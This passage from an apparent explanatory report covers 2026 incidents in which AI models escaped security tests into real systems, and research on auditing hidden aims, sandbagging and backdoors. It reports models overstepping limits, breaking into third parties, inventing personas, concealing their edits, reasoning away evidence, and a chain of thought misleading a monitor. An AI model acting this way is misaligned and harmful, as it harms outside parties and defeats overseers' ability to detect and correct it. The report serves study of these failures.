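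According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, four models got into real systems in seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and in one run it downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically, went looking for it, and broke into an unrelated system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the test didn't work, and it eventually got into a third party's machine.

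Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the repository most people use to install Python software. It had spent most of the session getting the account it needed to do this. PyPI removed the package less than an hour later, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

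Anthropic found the incidents only because it searched for them after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had escaped from a test and entered another company's systems. A first search of about 141,000 test runs missed the Opus 4.6 case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) found no other incidents as severe.

### The explanation in July

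Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure of the models themselves to behave as their makers intended. Anthropic had told the models to attack a target and had wrongly told them that they couldn't reach the internet. It argued that, because such exercises often contain realistic details, a model that encountered a real system could reasonably take it for part of the exercise.

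The evidence for this came from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Early in the session, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It was somewhat encouraging that the research model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real.

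If this explanation were right, the main remedy would be to isolate the tests properly and describe them accurately. If the models instead tended to keep going regardless of what they found, better isolation would still be necessary, but the same behavior might recur wherever that isolation failed.

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the incidents to security failures and two faults in the models. One was "motivated reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it keep a convenient belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

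### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

In one of the tests behind this change, researchers took each result that Mythos 5 had received during the session, such as a web page or a server's reply, and showed it to a copy of the model that had seen nothing else. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described the result as part of the simulation, and for 27% it didn't address the question.

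The model could therefore recognise the signs. But the gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies were answering a direct question that nobody had asked Mythos 5. The copies also hadn't read the prompt that ruled out internet access, which gave Mythos 5 a legitimate reason for doubt.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the prompt could matter. Suppose a clue is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. A fresh copy that starts with even odds should then put the chance that the system is real at 67%. A model that reads the clue just as correctly but starts at 1%, because its operator has told it there is no internet, should move only to 2%. But after ten independent clues of this kind, the odds have shifted by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the second model should put the chance at about 91%.

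So a reasonable model might begin by doubting that the internet was real, but it should doubt less as clues accumulate. Mythos 5 came to doubt it more. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later jumped to about 40%, just after the software had condensed the record into a summary. Clues from an elaborate simulation wouldn't be independent, so the arithmetic above overstates the evidence that the internet was real, but it's hard to see why good reasoning would make the model more confident that it was in a simulation as the session went on.

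Its answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question promised a private note that the operators wouldn't see. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. It stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

### Changing the record and running it again

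If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed nothing was real, signs of reality should have made it attack less often. The researchers tested this by editing the transcript just before a decision and letting the model continue from that point many times.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, researchers added technical details that made the network look more clearly real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

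Mythos 5 changed its behavior only when the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet. It then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. What it wrote about the simulation therefore had at least some bearing on its actions. The results fit a model that stops when it is certain of doing harm and continues when it only might be, which is close to the ordinary meaning of recklessness.

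The same method gave different results for the other two models that Anthropic studied closely.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Continued against the real company in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
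| Research model | None | Backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | The company's name and details made to look fake | 0% |
| Research model | Its reasoning made to begin by stating that the target was real | 100% |

Opus 4.7 had written that the company was real but that attacking it was part of the exercise. The replays support this account, because the model's behavior changed a great deal in response to evidence about permission but not in response to evidence about whether the company was real. However, the model had hardly looked for evidence about permission, and it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

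The research model was the encouraging case in July, but the 5.5% makes it much less encouraging. If every ten further actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of backing off, it would probably have stopped fairly soon, since the chance of it continuing for 500 more actions would be 0.945⁵⁰, or about 6%. But if the same features of the record kept leading to the same decision, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

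Another experiment tested how long an instruction continues to affect the model. The researchers inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next step, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and in none without the message. The full session ran to nearly 1,900 actions, so an operator who states the limits once at the beginning can't rely on the model to still follow them at the end.

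These replays have weaknesses. The edited records may not look natural, another Claude model invented some of the computers' replies, and every replay begins with a model already well into an attack. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking seems doubtful for finding out why a model acted, because changing the evidence exposed faults in the July explanation, which came from reading the chain of thought.

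### What "motivated reasoning" can mean for a model

Motivated reasoning usually means finding reasons for a conclusion because one wants it to be true. Nobody can check directly what Mythos 5 wanted, but the term can also describe a testable pattern of behaviour, in which a model in the middle of a task is more likely to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue than it would be if nothing depended on the answer. The fresh copies, the falling admissions and the answers withdrawn under questioning all support the claim that Mythos 5 behaved this way.

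The model's statements don't show what it believed. It may have misjudged the clues and concluded that it was in a simulation. It may have recognized that the systems were real and written something else. Or it may have had no settled view, and remarked that it was in a simulation because it had so often done so before continuing earlier in the same record. Its answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of one stable belief, but a model with no stable belief would also contradict itself. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

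The researchers also looked at activations, using a tool that translates them into ordinary sentences, which sometimes contain fabricated content. Of 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, the tool's output for 44 (19%) indicated that the surroundings were real. With a second tool, the researchers found that concepts such as "probably" and "perhaps" were active slightly more often where the model was describing the setting as simulated than in comparable text (11.6% of the time against 8.2%). These results hint that the model may have had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic rightly calls them inconclusive on their own.

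The reasoning text also misled an automated monitor, a Claude model that Anthropic uses to check transcripts afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness. When the monitor reviewed the incident with the chain of thought included, it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that no harm was being done. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. The same monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model had identified the harm and written about it. A chain of thought can therefore help a reviewer detect harm or mislead the reviewer, who may not know in advance which to expect. Developers also worry that reasoning text will become less informative if training rewards models for how it reads.

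### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in late July. It had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

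In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempts at concealment in its own four incidents. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

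Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but no one should apply this rate to other settings. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the model to think that no legitimate solution existed. The prompt can't be the whole cause, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

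AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, under which a model that expected real harm would have held back. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

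Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. These models have mistaken the real internet for a simulated copy, unlike a person shooting enemies in a video game, who knows that it's a game. A model that does harm whenever it thinks that nothing is real is safe only if it is never wrong about that.

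### Newer models in re-enactments

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them. An automated tester simulated each model's surroundings and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. A run counted as severely harmful if the model took a step such as deceiving a person, inventing an identity or breaking into a third party's system. A second test gave models other computing tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in.

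| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are clearly improvements on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says. But compared with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, they did somewhat worse at capture the flag and much better at staying in the sandbox. The first column looks like one very bad model among several mediocre ones, rather than steady progress.

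The absolute figures probably overstate the danger, since the tester was trying to provoke the models. A more awkward problem is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic's tests before release gave little warning about Mythos 5. In its launch summary, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 did more than twice as badly in the later capture-the-flag test. The earlier tests had never included a security exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

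### Better training or better at noticing tests

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or evaluation awareness.

A model that notices a test may behave worse or better as a result. If it takes its surroundings for a simulation, it may assume that it can't cause harm and behave worse, as Mythos 5 apparently did. It may also behave better than it would in ordinary use because it suspects that somebody is judging its conduct. Anthropic gives this second possibility in its September assessment as a reason auditing will get harder. It was already a practical concern with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's figure, cited in the Institute for Security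 and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, that model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.

Direct evidence supports the training explanation. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks designed to teach limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded only accepting failure. Staff found the version without this practice more usable, its results on alignment tests were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training, when its average score for biased reasoning was 5.2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Further training with more of the tasks about limits lowered the score to 2.8, while the training that produced the released model had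 lowered it only to 4.1.

This shows that training changed behaviour in simulated tests, but not whether the model learned to respect limits or to recognise tests about limits, because either would lower the score. Records of real events allow a better comparison, and Anthropic has a few. It placed newer models at decision points in the original incidents and let them take one turn. Mythos 5.1 declined to go ahead in about 75–85% of replays, depending on the incident. Opus 5 declined every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident and almost never in the research model's incident. These records contain real responses from the internet, so they should be harder to dismiss as staged, and they support the view that Mythos 5.1 has improved. But a single turn in the middle of another model's attack is weak evidence of what a model would do if it started afresh.

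Outside checks would help, but there have been few so far. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute for testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It did sign an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December 2026, so nearly everything known about the incidents comes from Anthropic.

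### Models that work for the score

Anthropic didn't trace Mythos 5's behaviour to a single cause, but its training offers a plausible one. Many of the training tasks are simulations or don't touch the real world, and Anthropic suspects that this may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in certain tasks on imitation websites and applications, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the setting was simulated. It once used a colleague's payment card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox anyway, which was true in training. The model could therefore have learned to finish the task even when this harms other people, just as the AI fighter pilots learned head-on attacks in a simulator that didn't penalise collisions. However, the rate of such episodes fell as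 Mythos 5's training went on, so training wasn't obviously encouraging them.

A more deliberate experiment supports the general idea. Anthropic trained a model to cheat, or "reward hack", on 80 flawed tasks, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack by OpenAI's models. This model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while Anthropic's ordinary models, including Mythos 5, never did. Evidently, habits learned by cheating at harmless tasks can spread to harmful ones. But the experiment doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did, since Mythos 5 passed this test.

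Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure the objective itself in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). A model whose objective is to help its users normally behaves the same way as one whose objective is a high score, because the grader rewards what users want. To separate the two, the researchers taught a model that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader rewarded. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards seeking a high score, though o3 is an old model and released models do get safety training.

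Smaller breaches turned up more often. Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the constraint. The classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for what it was doing. In only 0.5% did it excuse itself by reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic doesn't know how closely these mild cases relate to the attack on PyPI. They still matter for testing, because a model that breaks rules where it expects no check will look better behaved in tests than it is.

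## Models with planted hidden aims and what auditors can find

Nobody knows for certain why Mythos 5 attacked, so Anthropic's account can't be checked against a known answer. To measure how well such investigations work, researchers run auditing games. One team trains a model to have an aim hidden from a second team, which then tries to find it. The researchers can check the second team's answer because they know the real aim.

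### A model that plays to its grader

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The planted aim concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this aim. The model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

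The model's aim was to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. Adding chocolate to every recipe was a symptom of that aim, so an auditor who noticed only the chocolate would not have found the aim itself.

Three of the four human teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that some of the teams made good use of interpretability tools. People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic set AI agents the same task many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the aim in 13% of runs, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Single agents tended to stick with an early idea. Anthropic had also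 used this exercise to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

The agents relied heavily on interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data. The search engine makes this game much easier, since an agent that searches the right part of the data for "reward model" finds the invented study almost at once. People who buy a finished model rarely get its training data, so what an auditor can learn from the model itself matters more to them. Researchers have built several tools to read a model's activations.

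### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, also learn to rebuild the activations from that list. The list is sparse because nearly all its entries are zero. A common version trains to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the entries in the list)

where no entry can be negative and λ sets how strongly training favours short lists.

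The three arrows used earlier to explain superposition show why the second term matters. They were A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the layer's two units have activations of −1 and 1.74. The list (0, 2, 0), meaning twice B and nothing else, rebuilds these exactly. So does (1, 3, 1), because equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out. The entries of the first list add up to 2 and those of the second to 5, so training favors the first.

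People or other models then label each entry by looking at the texts that give it a high value. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A concept that rarely occurs in the text used to train the autoencoder may get no entry, which is a problem when the auditor is looking for something unusual.

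### Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the target model keeps a word secret. An auditor can take the activations from the moment the target model begins its reply, ask the oracle which concepts are present, and look for one that appears nowhere in the conversation.

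The drawback is that an oracle can guess its answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently invented a story about memorable brand names.

A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need a question. It consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, which researchers measure as

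fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and their reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the reconstructions explain 0.7 of the variance. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained explained 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used this tool to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they later found some with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

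Nothing in the training of a natural language autoencoder requires its text to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study of a small open model, trained one that started from entirely implausible descriptions. That autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details in their own tool's output, such as the name of a Korean king who didn't appear in the text. General themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred over several tokens. These patterns help when using the tool to generate ideas, but an accident inquiry would need stronger evidence.

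They then repeated the Marks audit with AI agents. Agents that could talk to the model and use the natural-language autoencoder sometimes found the planted aim without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the activations, and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected the model's habits.

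This is the best result so far for reading a hidden aim directly from a model. But the researchers chose to read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work on the same model had located the relevant feature. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models. An auditor who didn't know the aim would have no such hint about which layer to read.

### AuditBench

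An auditing method that works on one planted aim may fail on others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was flattery, which shows in almost any conversation. Another was a slight, secret preference for Russia's interests that appeared only in discussions of policy.

The researchers planted each behaviour using either fictional reports that described it or example conversations that showed it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models in total.

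The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
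| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message, written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

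The three best tools worked without inspecting the model's internals, by getting it to produce text in situations where its training against confession had less effect. Even these tools require the auditor to control the exact form of the input, which a customer of a chat service may not be able to do.

How researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as which tool auditors used. The next table compares the average results of tools that read or alter activations with those of chat alone.

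| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of the tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 34% with or without them |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

One planted behaviour was hostility to AI regulation. In models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker concealment, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an activation oracle. But in models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger concealment, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Testing a tool only on the easier models would therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

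A tool could also produce good evidence without helping the agent. The agent never used the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. The change meant to increase honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by late 2026 standards, so a newer one might make better use of the evidence.

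### Telling a planted model from a clean one

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the agent had this information. A buyer first has to determine whether a model has one at all, and needs to know how often an audit raises a false alarm.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. They mixed these with two versions that had no such training. A researcher working with an automated auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours.

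On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one saboteur. It had produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and in some of them the model plainly said it intended to sabotage, but the averages and the overall summary obscured these statements. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. This was also an easy case, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to avoid detection.

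Auditors did much worse against opponents who were trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about models that hide their abilities during tests. The auditors classified one model in five correctly, and two in five once they had more access.

### Why did the model misread the function?

Most errors a buyer will meet weren't planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same tools help explain odd behaviour that arose in ordinary training. They judged each explanation by whether it predicted how the model would respond to an edited prompt.

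In their main example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers.

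The input names may have caused the error. The names "max" and "min" suggest that the function returns a value between them, but it doesn't. If so, changing the names should remove the error even though the calculation stays the same. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 answer in 30. It returned with "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, but not with "multiplier" and "offset".

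A commander or an accident investigator could use this kind of explanation. It shows what to change and when to expect the same mistake again, though it doesn't cover how Gemma works internally.

Karvonen and colleagues built a prediction test from many such experiments. A language model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. In some trials it could also use one of the tools for reading activations. The score in the table is the chance that it gave a higher probability to an edit that caused a substantial change than to one that didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

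| Tool available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two of the tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model and when the researchers allowed more tool calls or rewrote the instructions.

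The tools did affect the answers. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predicting model wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, it had leaned towards the right answer.

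Karvonen and colleagues also examined published case studies of natural-language autoencoders. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each odd behaviour, such as the sudden switch into Russian, and asked for likely causes. The models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. The autoencoders may still have sped up those investigations, but a good guesser without access to the activations would often have suggested the same cause.

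Asking a model about itself didn't give special insight either. The researchers trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the predictions improved. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the improvement was no evidence of introspection.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A planted aim tends to show up in a model's activations even when it is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a model with a secret loyalty to Russia answers a question about port fees in Brazil. If the concept "Russian interests" is active, an auditor will notice, because the question has nothing to do with Russia. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow extra training, of the sort used to plant an aim, leaves clearly readable traces, which suggests that the standard auditing games may be easier than the real task.

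In the case of the misread function, the concepts "max", "min" and "range" are also active, as they should be, because they are in the prompt. An investigator needs the link between these names and the wrong answer. The natural-language autoencoder's explanations included such a link for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

If a ministry buying a model to summarise intelligence fears that the supplier or an intruder has planted a loyalty in it, the ministry should ask for access to the model's internals and the freedom to prompt it in unusual formats. Evidence of a planted loyalty would be strong grounds to refuse the model, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because auditors did so badly against the stronger concealment in AuditBench.

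To find ordinary errors, the ministry would do better to edit the inputs it gives the model. It could swap the names of two countries in a report, reorder the paragraphs or remove a rumour, and count how often the summary changes. This needs no access to the model's internals, but someone has to think of the right edit. A full investigation by an AI agent cost Karvonen and colleagues about one to two dollars.

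Some questions cannot be tested by changing only the relevant part of a prompt. For example, when a model behaves well, it is hard to remove its suspicion of being tested without changing anything else in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit and say their result matters mainly as a warning about such cases, where people rely on the tools because they have no other way to check.

### Backdoors that no test can find

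An auditor may see a planted aim at work, but a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. A model with a backdoor could summarise reports faultlessly for years, then omit a troop movement from its summary of any report containing a certain phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors in language models could persist through safety training. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their review of the field that simple classifiers called probes, which read a model's activations, have since detected such models switching to their planted behaviour.

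*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, however, that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. For example, a bank might pay a dishonest company to train a classifier that decides whether to approve loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whatever decision it likes by very slightly altering any application.

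Let D be any test that the customer could run in a practical amount of time, with the answer "backdoor" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

| P(D answers "backdoor" for the tampered model) − P(D answers "backdoor" for an honest one) |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. The test may be as clever as anyone likes. It still does no better than an alarm that rings equally often for guilty and innocent models.

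What the company can achieve depends on what the customer can see.

| | Customer can only submit inputs | Customer can inspect the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer of random units |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random data, are too hard to solve |

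A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. In the first case, the tampered model differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding such an input by testing would require forging a signature. If one pattern in 2¹²⁸ is valid, a billion random tests a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding a valid one. The 3/n rule for clean test records would give a very low failure rate, even though the company could cause a failure whenever it wanted.

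An engineer who can inspect the model's internals has a better chance of finding a backdoor. TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) points out that close inspection of the architecture would reveal the components that check signatures.

Inspection fails in the second case. Both types of model begin with a layer of random numbers. The company uses the agreed training method and data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. Even a customer who sees every parameter and all the training data can't detect the substitution without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

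The result rules out a general guarantee that enough inspection will always find such a backdoor. It isn't evidence that any model in use contains one, and nobody has proved it for large language models, which train quite differently.

It also limits what a certificate can guarantee. Suppose an honest training method produces a classifier that no small change to the input can fool. A dishonest company could deliver a backdoored version that looks the same but can be fooled on every input. Any quick check that passed the honest classifier and failed the backdoored one would detect the backdoor, which the assumptions rule out.

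Goldwasser and colleagues considered ways to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. More training may not help, since backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows roughly how much the company alters inputs to trigger the backdoor, but a company that knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. A customer could also supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the company ran the training correctly. This is expensive and doesn't help a customer who needs the company's expertise as well as its computers.

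An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is weaker than one who controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on such examples. If the model can learn the rule from them, a defender with as many correctly labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. The attack fails if the rule is too hard for the model to learn. In tests on four language models, the defender could learn every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

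This is reassuring about what a defender can do after an attack is discovered. Before then, the defender has no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof covers only how to work out a backdoor's rule, not how to detect that a backdoor exists.

### How far to trust the inside view

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei argues that behaviour is a poor guide to deceit because a deceitful model would behave well on purpose. He compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants a "true 'MRI for AI'", a scan that would detect lying, power-seeking and other faults before a model is released. He strongly expects this to exist within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

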